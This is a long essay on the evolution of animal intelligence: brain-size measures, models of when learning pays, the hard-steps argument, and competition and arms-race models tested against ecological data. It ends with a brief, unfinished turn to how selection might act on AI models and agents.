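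However, all of this evidence is correlational. A species with a rich diet and a large brain may have evolved the brain because it ate well, or it may eat well because it is clever. Heldstab and colleagues acknowledge that most comparative methods can't distinguish between these explanations. The studies also aren't fully independent, since Karin Isler or Carel van Schaik co-wrote the mammal study, the 2022 review and the 2025 comparison.

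The review's main conclusion is that intelligence drives the evolution of larger brains only where it improves an animal's energy balance, unless its other benefits are very large. Intelligence takes energy, but its benefit can be anything that leads to more surviving offspring. For example, a guppy that escapes a predator gets no food by doing so, but it lives to breed again.

### When learning beats fixed behaviour

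An animal can cope with some changes without learning. Many birds begin courtship when the days lengthen and migrate when the days shorten. Kawecki points out that selection can build such a response over many generations because the same signal comes before the same season every year. Learning is useful for what evolution could not prepare an animal for, such as which of this year's fruits is poisonous.

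Suppose an animal eats ten meals in its life and each time has to choose between a good fruit and a bad one. An animal with fixed behaviour always eats orange fruit. A learner picks at random the first time and then follows what it learned from that meal, but the larger brain this requires uses the equivalent of one good meal.

| Which fruit is good | Good meals with fixed behaviour | Good meals with learning, less the cost |
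|---|---|---|
| Always orange | 10 | 8.5 |
| Changes at random between generations, but not within a lifetime | 5 on average | 8.5 |
| Changes at random with every meal | 5 on average | 4 |

Learning does better than fixed behaviour only in the second world, where an animal's own past is a good guide to the present but its species' past is not. In the first world, the learner wastes effort discovering what a fixed animal does from birth, and in the third there is nothing to discover. The average of 5 in the second row overstates how well fixed behaviour does, because the animals get ten good meals in some generations and none in others, when they would presumably starve.

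Neither condition has to hold perfectly. If the good fruit never changes within a lifetime, the learner does better as long as orange is good in fewer than 85% of generations. If orange is good in half of generations, the learner does better as long as the first meal correctly predicts each later one more than about 61% of the time.

The fruit fly experiment met both conditions. The experimenters changed which fruit was bitter between generations, so no inherited preference for orange or pineapple could succeed for long, but they kept it the same between a fly's first experience and the test. If orange had been safe in every generation, flies that preferred it from birth would probably have done as well as the learners, without the drawbacks of learning.

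An animal can be too quick to abandon what it has learned. *The quick are the dead* tested young pheasants on reversal learning and then followed them in the wild, where the birds that were slower to give up what they had first learned survived longer. Perhaps what a young pheasant learns about food and danger usually stays true, so it does better not to abandon it after one misleading experience. The finding is only a correlation, and the fast and slow learners may have differed in other ways. But a test that counts quick reversal as intelligence may be measuring a trait that harms pheasants.

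Learning also needs enough time to be useful. In the second world, an animal that eats only two meals gets an average of one good meal from fixed behaviour, but only half a good meal from learning after subtracting its cost. The two are equal at three meals, and learning does better from four onwards. Parents can make learning worthwhile sooner by feeding their young while they learn from mistakes, as humans do for years.

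## Have animal lineages become steadily more intelligent?

The experiments on guppies and fruit flies suggest that intelligence is a net benefit only in some circumstances. If so, some lineages should have gained intelligence while others lost it or stayed as they were. If it helps almost everywhere, most lineages should have become more intelligent over time. To find out which happened, researchers usually have to start by measuring the space inside skulls.

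### What a skull reveals about a mind

A growing brain leaves an imprint on the bone around it. Palaeontologists copy the space inside the skull with latex, plaster or, more recently, a CT scan, and call the copy an endocast. The endocast is somewhat larger than the brain was, because the skull also held fluid, membranes and blood vessels (*From fossils to mind*).

Large animals tend to have large brains, so the size of a brain means little until one allows for the size of the body. The usual method is to calculate the brain expected in a mammal of the same weight:

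expected brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

The encephalization quotient is an animal's actual brain mass divided by its expected brain mass. An animal with a quotient of 2 has a brain twice as large as expected.

Researchers have usually set b at about 2/3 or 3/4, and the choice can change which of two animals has the higher quotient. If one mammal is 1,000 times heavier than another, its brain should be 100 times heavier if b is 2/3 and 178 times heavier if b is 3/4. If its brain is actually 140 times heavier, its quotient is 40% higher than the smaller animal's when b is 2/3, but 21% lower when b is 3/4.

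Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, compared 1,504 mammal species and concluded that no single exponent b fits them all. The same proportional increase in body mass adds about 44% less to the brain in the largest mammals than in the smallest. The usual formula therefore underestimates how large big animals' brains are for their bodies. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found similar curves almost everywhere among 4,679 species from seven classes of animals.

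Fossils add another problem, because researchers must estimate body weight from bones. Most studies of whales had reported two rapid increases in relative brain size, the first about 34 million years ago. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that researchers had estimated body size differently for whales before and after that date, and that this inconsistency had produced a false pattern.

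Even an accurate quotient is a weak guide to intelligence, and birds are the clearest example. *Bird brains* describes a count by Olkowicz and colleagues in which parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. The birds' neurons are small and tightly packed, and many are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while mammals have 0.26. An endocast would not show how many neurons a brain had, how tightly they were packed or where they were.

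Mammals of similar weight can also divide their brain tissue differently between functions. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, point out that a polar bear weighs about as much as a California sea lion and has a brain twice as large. But relative to the regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions associated with higher cognition. Few researchers have tested how well polar bears solve problems, so it is hard to say which animal is more intelligent.

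Brain size still gives some indication of intelligence. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that innovation in birds correlates with brain size, both absolute and relative to body size, and with the number of neurons in the pallium.

### Mammals whose bodies outgrew their brains

In the nineteenth century, Édouard Lartet and Othniel Marsh proposed that mammals' brains had grown larger relative to their bodies over time. The psychologist Harry Jerison later quantified the idea. *Necdin*, a review of a protein found in neurons, cites his work and gives encephalization quotients (brain size relative to that expected for body size) of about 0.25 for mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs and more than 7 for modern humans. This comparison exaggerates the trend because it compares typical early mammals with the living species that has the highest quotient. As with complexity,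 a rise in the maximum does not show a general trend.

Jerison's account of how it happened was more specific. He thought that after the dinosaurs died out, mammals at first became larger versions of their ancestors, with brains that grew only enough to keep pace with their bodies. Relative brain size rose later. He based this on a small number of skulls of uncertain age. (He later helped to make the evidence easier to check. Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, shared scans of 172 endocasts and brains from the past 60 million years.)

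Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues tested his account with 34 new CT scans, half of them of mammals from the Paleocene, the ten million years after the extinction (*Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, 2022). Earlier data brought their total to more than 100 skulls covering nearly 200 million years, according to Brooklyn College's *Associate professor Stephen Chester helps answer when did our extinct mammal relatives*.

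Bertrand and colleagues found that relative brain size fell in the Paleocene. Brains grew, but bodies grew faster. For example, if a lineage becomes eight times heavier, the formula with b = 2/3 predicts a brain four times heavier. If the brain only triples, the quotient falls by a quarter. Such animals had more brain tissue in total than their ancestors, so they were not necessarily less intelligent, but Bertrand and colleagues think most of the new tissue controlled the larger body.

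Relative brain size then rose separately in several groups during the Eocene, between 56 and 34 million years ago. These included early primates, rodents, carnivores, horses and their relatives, and the group that contains cattle and whales. The neocortex, which combines information from the senses, expanded, while the regions that process smell became a smaller part of the brain. Meat-eaters and omnivores came to have larger brains for their body size than plant-eaters.

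The Paleocene was about as close as history has come to Scott Alexander's newly empty land, where weak competition is supposed to let unusual traits develop. Mammals first evolved bigger bodies. Their relative brain size rose only after ecosystems had filled up and, Bertrand and colleagues argue, competition had intensified. They inferred the role of competition from skulls and did not measure it directly. But the timing counts against the idea that relaxed competition let mammals evolve relatively large brains.

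Clade sorting, in which some groups outlast others, may also have raised the average. Many of the smaller-brained groups that did well in the Paleocene later died out. More recent extinctions show a similar pattern. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that disappeared in roughly the past 100,000 years. After statistical corrections, the living species had brains 53% larger on average. If those corrections ignored the curve that Venditti and colleagues describe, they may have exaggerated the difference, because large animals suffered most in these extinctions.

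### A trend in three orders of mammals

Smaers and colleagues examined 107 extinct and 1,311 living mammal species and divided them into 30 groups, each with a different relationship between brain and body size. The largest-brained mammals had evolved in very different ways. Elephants grew enormous, but their brains grew even faster than their bodies. *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants, had a brain only about 20% of the expected size, according to *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2 shows that ketogenesis is not essential*. The bodies of toothed whales' ancestors seem to have shrunk more than their brains did, and dolphins later evolved smaller bodies and larger brains. An increase in relative brain size can therefore reflect selection for a smaller body as well as for a larger brain.

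Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve fitted the data far better than ten separate straight lines, one for each large order or cluster of orders. But many of the 30 groups that Smaers and colleagues identified lie within orders, so this comparison does not rule out real differences between some of them.

After allowing for the curve, Venditti and colleagues looked for trends by estimating how much relative brain size had changed along the whole line of descent leading to each species. Species whose lineages had changed more should have larger brains for their body size if the change was mostly upward, but not if increases and decreases balanced out. Only primates, carnivores and rodents showed a significant upward trend, which was strongest in primates. Brain mass rose along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass rose along fewer than 65%.

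This is good evidence of a driven trend, one biased upward within lineages, in primates. The three orders contain about half of the species in the sample, though, so "only three orders" makes the trend sound rarer than it is. Venditti and colleagues also inferred ancestral brain sizes from living species, so they could have missed reversals that fossils would reveal. Bertrand and colleagues mention that an earlier comparison without Paleocene fossils had suggested that relative brain size increased after the dinosaurs died out, but the skulls they studied show that it fell.

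Outside mammals, brains did not always grow larger, even over very long periods. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes how the ceratosaurs, two-legged dinosaurs that were probably warm-blooded, kept small brains for about 150 million years. One of the last, *Majungasaurus*, seems to have had a brain organised much like a crocodile's. Among warm-blooded animals, brains clearly became much larger only in mammals and the dinosaur group that includes birds, and probably also in the flying reptiles called pterosaurs.

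### Lineages whose brains shrank

When the ancestors of bats evolved into small flying animals, their brains shrank more than their bodies. The equations fitted by Smaers and colleagues give a 20-gram bat a brain of about 0.44 grams, compared with 0.94 grams for a mammal of that weight with the ancestral relationship between brain and body size. Some of this gap may come from fitting straight lines, since a curve would also predict smaller brains in very small mammals. Flight is a plausible cause of the shrinkage, because a heavier animal needs more energy to fly.

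Old World fruit bats later reversed part of the decrease in brain size, so flight did not rule out a larger brain. For a body mass of 100 grams, their expected brain mass is about 2.0 grams, compared with 1.3 grams for other bats.

Domesticated mammals also tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives. People feed and protect domesticated animals, so the benefits of a large brain may no longer make up for the energy it uses, but breeders have also selected for tameness, which could have changed the brain directly. Either way, the decrease took thousands of years at most, much faster than the trends in fossils.

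These cases fit the idea that selection adjusts brain size to an animal's way of life, but they are weaker evidence of lost intelligence. Birds adapted to flight partly by packing more neurons into less space, so an animal that loses half a gram of brain need not lose ability in proportion.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Crows make tools and plan for future needs, as *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* notes, although their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 300 million years ago. A mammal's cortex is a layered sheet, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of neurons. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, parrots and crows have at least as many neurons in the forebrain as primates with much larger brains. Octopuses are even more distantly related to mammals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps"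 model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) points out that octopuses use tools, although their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny and rather unintelligent marine worm.

Advanced problem solving evolved more than once among apes, toothed whales, crows, parrots and octopuses. Drift is a poor explanation for this repeated evolution, because the ability needs a lot of coordinated tissue that uses much energy. Selection must have favoured it in several quite different lineages, so it does not depend on a primate's hands or the layout of a mammal's brain.

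A list of clever animals is a poor guide to how often selection favours intelligence, because it leaves out the lineages that could have become more intelligent but did not. The octopus's relatives include clams, which are very successful without a central brain. Some cases on the list may also not be fully independent. Parrots and songbirds are close relatives, so they may have inherited their densely packed neurons from a common ancestor.

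We also can't tell from repeated gains in intelligence what it was for. Apes, crows and dolphins often live in complicated societies, but most octopuses are fairly solitary. In marsupials, *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found no clear link between brain size and the pressures that might have favoured larger brains. The only clear association was with litter size, which relates to the demands of a larger brain rather than its benefits.

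### The human brain

Brain size tripled in the human lineage over about four million years. Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals.

The usual explanations all involve selection for better thinking. The ecological explanation is that our ancestors had to find and process food that was difficult to get. The social one is that they had to form alliances and keep track of other people's relationships. The cultural one is that culture favoured learning, because each generation could build on the skills of the last. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that social complexity is associated with a larger neocortex in primates, but that critics object to how such studies choose their variables. The explanations are hard to separate because the pressures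 they describe reinforce each other. For example, a group that hunts together faces both an ecological problem and a social one, and its children have more to learn.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the brain expands without direct selection for a larger brain. The model starts with ancestors the size of australopithecines, early relatives of humans with brains about as large as a chimpanzee's, and reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven later human species. Selection in the model favours more ovarian follicles late in development, and the brain expands because its size is genetically linked to the number of follicles. This link appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what seems to be cumulative culture.

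The model shows that selection can greatly enlarge an organ without acting directly on its size. This would not make the human brain an accident, since ecology and culture still matter. The model's success is not evidence that human ancestors had this genetic link, which researchers would have to look for separately.

According to Hawks in *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, scientists used to assume that the increase was gradual, but newer fossils have revealed much more variation among ancient species. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa a few hundred thousand years ago, had a small brain even though larger-brained humans already existed. Yet *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* reports that the shape of its frontal cortex had changed from the ancestral form, so the brain's organisation could evolve without much growth.

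Some researchers think human brains have shrunk slightly in the past few thousand years, but others have reanalysed the skulls and dispute this. Even if brains did shrink, that would not show that people became less intelligent, because a small change in volume is a poor guide to what a brain can do.

### The planets where nobody asks

Human intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet we have been able to study closely, but this is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Whether intelligence arises on one habitable planet in ten or one in a billion, the people who wonder about it live on a planet where it arose, so an observer selection effect makes our own existence a poor guide to how probable intelligence was.

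In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to use the timing of human evolution to infer how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. As Mills and colleagues explain, he noted that we evolved about 5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly half the 10 billion years for which a star like the Sun burns steadily. He assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifespan of stars. If intelligence usually took much less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should probably have appeared on a younger Earth. If it usually took about that long, the match between the two timescales would be an odd coincidence. But if it usually took far longer, most stars would stop burning steadily before intelligence evolved on their planets, and on the few planets where it did evolve, it would tend to appear fairly late.

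Carter proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. If a step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet has 10 billion, about one planet in ten completes it in time. If two such steps have to happen in order, about one planet in 200 completes both.

On a planet that does complete n hard steps within the available time T, the chance that it had already finished by an earlier time t is about (t/T)^n. The average finishing time is therefore

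nT / (n + 1)

On successful planets, the last hard step happens on average halfway through the available time if there is one such step, two-thirds of the way through if there are two, and five-sixths if there are five. If each step were a thousand times less likely, far fewer planets would succeed, but these averages would hardly change, so observers cannot tell from the timing alone how lucky they were.

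Carter first estimated that there had been one or two hard steps, because the Sun has about half its life left. But newer models suggest that land plants, and perhaps the whole biosphere, will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. We would then have appeared about 70–80% of the way through the available time, which is roughly when the last of two to four hard steps would occur on average. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter considered a larger number and asked whether the origin of life was one of the steps.

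### Were the steps really hard?

Mills and colleagues examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This even spacing, which supporters of the model see as evidence for it, is weaker support than it seems, because the model predicts equal gaps only on average. In a single history, chance would usually make the longest gap far more than three times the shortest.

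The better argument is that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that an event that seems unique need not have been improbable. It may have happened several times, with most of the evidence since lost. Biologists long thought that photosynthetic compartments had evolved from an engulfed bacterium only once, in the ancestors of plants and algae more than a billion years ago. They then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own in much the same way, independently, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

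Once an evolutionary step has happened, its results may also prevent it from happening again. Early life could have outcompeted any new life that began later, and photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had started. Humans may similarly have driven Neanderthals and other relatives to extinction, though researchers still dispute this.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans might have arrived late even if nothing about their evolution was unlikely. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently. Oxygen has stayed near today's level for only about the last 400 million years, so Earth has been suitable for humans for about 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but they too could not have evolved on the early Earth, which had almost none. The lack of oxygen is a good reason for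 a long delay, though Carter had written that it was hard to think of one.

The oxygen argument does not make the hard-steps model wrong, and Mills and colleagues do not claim that it does. Oxygen might take much longer to build up on most planets than it did on Earth, in which case its rise would be a hard step. Oxygen also does not explain why only one lineage developed advanced technology in the last 400 million years, when plenty of animals could breathe. Astronomers may eventually be able to test part of the argument. If they find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets of the right age, neither photosynthesis nor the rise of oxygen was very unlikely.

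For now, crows, parrots and octopuses are better evidence than humans, because we could have asked the question even if they had never become intelligent. Their intelligence suggests that once a planet has animals with nervous systems, some are reasonably likely to evolve the ability to solve new problems. But octopuses and humans share every step up to their common ancestor, a worm, including the origin of life and of complex cells. These steps might have been extraordinarily unlikely, even if clever animals are common on planets where those steps have occurred.

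## Does a smarter competitor displace a simpler one once thinking has to be paid for?

Octopuses did not replace clams, and crows did not replace pigeons. Intelligence evolved in several lineages, but many simpler animals still live alongside them. Anyone who thinks smarter competitors win in the long run has to explain why these simpler animals have survived.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that they do win. A shell or a claw solves one kind of problem, and evolution needs many generations to replace it when the problem changes. Intelligence improves adaptation itself, because an intelligent agent can work out a new solution within its own lifetime. It can also use what it gains to become more capable, which helps it gain more. A lineage that only makes more copies of itself has stopped improving, so the essay expects better competitors to overrun it. Nothing in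 the argument sets a level at which more intelligence stops helping, so competition should favour it without limit. (The essay uses this claim to argue that very intelligent minds would not keep arbitrary goals, which is a separate question.)

The essay limits its claim to agents that compete in rich environments and improve themselves. According to the essay, the claim would be wrong if agents devoted to intelligence routinely lost to narrower ones in complex environments. Ecology is therefore a fair test of the essay's assumptions about competition, but a poor test of its assumptions about self-improvement, because animals can learn but can't redesign their own brains.

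### Energy and surplus intelligence

Critics of the argument point out that all thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any detail in an animal's picture of the world, and any extra deliberation, that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. They suggest this is why no animal is perfectly rational and why evolution took so long to produce humans. They accept that greater intelligence has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, so there has been something of an upward trend. But if the energy supply is fixed, they expect the winner to be whatever is just clever enough to find it and copy itself.

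The reader who replied to the essay with the example of ants argued similarly that small agents might do even better than ants if they could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful tricks from their competitors. Such agents could defeat much smarter ones by being fast, numerous and varied.

Defenders reply that intelligence brings in energy as well as using it, so the critics' case depends on the extra intelligence being unnecessary. They also say that intelligence is the ability to think hard when it helps, which doesn't require thinking hard all the time. A third reply is that groups combining very intelligent members with simple ones may win.

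Thinking only when it helps would save an animal little energy, because a brain needs nearly as much when there is nothing to solve. Intelligence can bring in more energy, but that doesn't tell us when the gain exceeds what the brain uses. The earlier cost–benefit model gave one answer for an animal on its own, but a competitor changes the calculation.

### Two species and one food

Suppose two species eat only the same food. As a species multiplies, it eats the food down until each animal finds just enough to replace itself before it dies. Ecologists, following David Tilman, call this level of food R*. The species with the lower R* displaces the other, because it can keep multiplying when food is too scarce for its competitor.

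Let the food level, R, be the number of units a simple animal can gather in a day. If the animal needs 10 units a day, its R* is 10. A smarter animal gathers 20% more at any food level, but its brain raises its needs by 30%, to 13 units. It just meets those needs when 1.2 × R = 13, so its R* is about 10.8.

If the smarter species lives alone, food settles at 10.8. If a few simple animals then arrive, each gathers 10.8 units a day and needs only 10, so they multiply until food falls to 10. The smarter animals now gather 12 units a day each, more than their rivals, but they need 13, so they die out.

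The smarter species wins only if its intelligence increases the food it gathers by a larger proportion than the food it needs. If the same brain let it gather 50% more, its R* would be 8.7 and the simple species would disappear. An animal's needs include the food required to replace itself, so a brain can lower R* by helping the animal live longer, or increase R* by making each offspring take more food to raise.

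The rule supports the critics' point about surplus intelligence but not their point about fast copying. R* depends on how well a species copes when food is scarce, not on how fast it breeds when food is plentiful. Fast breeding helps after a fire or flood leaves the survivors with plenty of food. If one species triples each generation and the other doubles, the faster one's numbers relative to the other's grow about 7.6-fold over five generations of plenty. Once food runs short, the species with the lower R* gains again, so the faster breeder needs disasters often enough to keep food plentiful. Surplus resources might help an animal support a brain that uses a lot of energy, as Scott Alexander's idea of slack suggests, but they can also favour whichever species breeds fastest.

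### A food that only the smarter species can reach

Now suppose that the smarter animals learn to crack a nut that the simple ones can't open. Each day 1,000 units of the shared food arrive and the animals eat all of it. Gathering nuts takes no time away from gathering the shared food. The populations settle at these levels:

| Nuts arriving per day, in units | Shared food level | Simple animals | Smarter animals |
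|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 200 | 9 | 0 | 92 |

With 50 units of nuts, both species persist because each recovers when it becomes rare. When the smarter animals are rare, they have the nuts almost to themselves. If the simple animals disappeared, the shared food would rise to about 10.3, enough for them to come back. This is the general reason species with different niches, or ways of making a living, can coexist.

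Once more than about 83 units of nuts arrive each day, the result reverses and the simple species dies out. This private supply is only a twelfth as large as the shared one. The smarter species is still worse at living on the shared food alone, but the nuts support so many smarter animals that they keep the shared food below the level the simple species needs.

The defenders are therefore right that access to a new resource can matter more than the energy a brain uses. Whether the simpler species then disappears depends on how much the two species rely on the same resources. It would be safe if it had enough food that the smarter species couldn't take. A clam, for example, filters plankton out of seawater, which a crow can't do however intelligent it is.

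### Animals released in new places

People have released animals in many places where their species had never lived, and the records include failures as well as successes. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined 645 introductions of 195 bird species. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, even after the team accounted for how much effort people put into introducing them.

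*Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) notes that mammals show the same pattern, and extends the test to 561 introductions of amphibians and reptiles. Larger-brained species did better in six of seven regions, but in three of those six the effect was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and two of those three had only one or two recorded failures. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support a large brain. That fits the R* rule, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

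The pattern does not extend to fish. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes a 2007 paper by the ecologist Drake, which found no link between brain size and success in 39 species. Parental care did matter. Fish that guard their eggs or bear live young did better than those that leave their eggs unguarded, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) also found no effect of brain size among parrots in the United States. Only the time since a species arrived clearly mattered. Parrots may be a weak test, since nearly all have large brains for their size.

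A more direct approach is to count how often birds do something new. In *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, Wang and Liu (2021) compared more than 3,800 published sightings of birds eating an unfamiliar food or using an unfamiliar feeding technique with records of 9,899 successful and 2,370 failed introductions of 247 species. More innovative species succeeded more often, and new techniques were more strongly linked to success than new foods. But among the 144 species with brain measurements, innovation did not correlate with brain size. This weakens the case for treating the 2005 result as evidence about intelligence, since brain size may help introduced birds in some other way. People are also more likely to see new behaviour in species that live near many birdwatchers, which can bias the counts.

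Innovation mattered less than the number of birds in the founding population. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) confirmed the effect of founding numbers in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, after another team claimed to find none. A small group can die out through bad luck, however clever its members are. Among introduced mammals, species that produce more young are more likely to establish themselves and spread, which gives some support to the ants' defender.

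These studies are good evidence that flexible behaviour helps birds in unfamiliar surroundings. They are much weaker evidence of displacement, because a new species can settle in a city park without driving out any of the birds already there.

The same ability may determine where clever birds live. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) compared over 1,200 bird species and found larger brains in those whose surroundings vary more through time. Their reconstruction fits the idea that brains grew after birds moved into more seasonal regions. Botero and Fristoe, whose research Birding Wire reported, found instead that birds that already had large brains were more likely to move into variable places. If they are right, intelligence helped birds settle in those habitats, but something else must explain why it evolved.

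### Bacteria, ants and humans by weight

If smarter competitors generally displaced simpler ones, the simplest organisms should be scarce by now. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of carbon in each major group of organisms.

| Group | Billions of tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Arthropods on land, such as insects and spiders | 0.2 |
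| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Bacteria outweigh humans by more than a thousand to one. The estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even the low end would be more than a hundred times the weight of humanity. Plants, which have no brains, make up about 80% of all life by weight.

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) draws on 489 studies to estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or some 2.5 million for each person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth as much as humans but more than all wild birds and mammals combined. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023) puts the dry weight of soil arthropods at about 200 million tonnes and the ants' share at about a tenth. Roughly half of dry weight is carbon, so those ants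 would contain about 10 million tonnes of it, which is roughly consistent with the first estimate.

Weight is a crude measure of success. Plants are heavy because they get energy directly from sunlight and because much of a tree is wood. Humans do far better by other measures. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that our crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, more than 150 times as much as our own bodies, and that the world's plants weigh about half what they did before civilisation. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) ranks us first among land animals for the living weight we move around, including travel by vehicle.

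Defenders of the essay exaggerate when they say that the cleverest species has taken all the local energy, but its effect on other species is plainly enormous. Bacteria have survived partly because about 90% of their mass is deep underground or beneath the sea floor, where that effect hardly reaches and a population can take from months to thousands of years to replace itself. Humans have never competed with them for food. The essay says the same of humans and ants, and adds that we could change ants' surroundings faster than they could adapt if they became rivals. That may be true, but it implies that being smarter does not in itself displace a species that lives in a different way.

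### The species that humans drove out

The essay's best evidence is the decline of large mammals. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, roughly half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out, and Bar-On and colleagues report that humans contributed. The mass of wild land mammals has since fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* cautions that any estimate of the earlier mass is very uncertain. If the true figure was higher, as the title suggests, the loss was greater.

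Humans eliminated these animals by hunting many of them and later taking over land for farming, not by surviving on less grass. Having other foods made humans more dangerous, much as the nuts made the smarter animals more dangerous in the example. A predator that depends on a single kind of prey becomes scarce when the prey does, which gives the prey a chance to recover. People could also eat fish, roots and small game, so they could stay numerous as mammoths became scarce and go on killing the last of them.

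The animals that disappeared included large mammals, which have some of the biggest brains on Earth but breed slowly and so are slow to replace their losses. Insects and bacteria, which are much simpler, lost far less to the first human hunters. A very intelligent species is also probably most dangerous to species that live as it does, because they share its niche. If humans did drive Neanderthals to extinction, they displaced perhaps their most intelligent competitor.

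The reply about combining smart and simple members also has some support here. Livestock now outweigh wild mammals by about 14 to one, and poultry outweigh wild birds by nearly three to one. Humans and their livestock have raised the total mass of mammals to about four times what it was before the extinctions, though that figure depends on the same uncertain estimate. Yet domestication tends to go with smaller brains, so the animals that human intelligence has made so abundant probably have smaller brains than their wild ancestors.

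### When rivals get smarter too

So far we have assumed that an animal's intelligence brings the same benefit however clever the others are. But animals often use their intelligence to outwit other animals. If foxes learn where rabbits feed, rabbits that vary their routes survive better, and then only a cleverer fox can catch them. In a social group, remembering who cheated helps partly because others are looking for ways to cheat without getting caught.

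In a simple version of such an arms race, two animals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined intelligence. Each unit of intelligence subtracts 2 from an animal's return, as in the earlier model. Against a rival with an intelligence of 1, an animal does best at about 6.1. The rival's best response is then about 11.4, and after a few more rounds both animals reach 12.5 and stop, because one more unit would subtract 2 and add slightly less than 2 to the expected return.

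By the end of the race, both animals are far more intelligent, but each wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed at 1. Each now spends 25 on its brain, so its average net gain has fallen from 48 to 25.

Even here, intelligence does not rise without limit. In general, it stops rising at V/4c, where V is the value of the prize and c is the cost of each unit of intelligence, so a more valuable prize or a lower cost would let it rise further. The outcome is less settled if the smarter animal always wins. A slight lead is then worth having until the brain costs as much as the whole prize, at a level of 50. But the loser bears the cost of its brain and gets nothing, so it would have done better with no brain. Some animals may give up the contest and live another way.

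Real races can also stop because something other than intelligence works better. Rabbits can evolve to run faster or dig deeper, and toads can evolve poison, which works against clever predators as well as stupid ones. The stakes may also differ between the two sides. A rabbit that loses dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal and can look for easier prey. Selection on foxes may then be too weak to keep the race going.

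The evidence for such races is mixed. The guppy experiments suggest that predators can make a larger brain worth having, and relative brain size rose in both carnivores and plant-eaters during the Eocene, as expected if they were in a race. But a richer food supply could have enlarged the brains of both without a race. Ceratosaurs had small brains even though some were large predators, and lemurs that live in groups have small brains for primates, so neither hunting nor social life guarantees a race.

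Competition within a species can also leave it vulnerable to simpler competitors. Suppose social rivalry keeps favouring the cleverest members of a species, and this raises what each animal needs from 10 units of food to 13 without making it any better at finding food. The species' R* has then risen to 13, so a simpler species that needs only 10 could displace it. The clever species survives if the same brain also helps it find more of the shared food or reach something its rival can't. That is plausible, since fruit flies bred to learn about one danger also became better at learning about another.

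## Will selection favour more powerful AI systems?

A rabbit that outwits a fox can breed and pass on the traits that helped it. By contrast, the developer of a successful AI model may run more copies of it, build a successor from the same design, or retire it. What selection favours in AI therefore depends on what people copy, what varies and who chooses.

A model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model gives good results. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly. Developers also turn models into agents, which can run code, search the web and take other actions with little supervision. An agent consists of a model, instructions, stored memories and tools, and people can copy or change each of these separately.

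| Stage | What people copy | What varies | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
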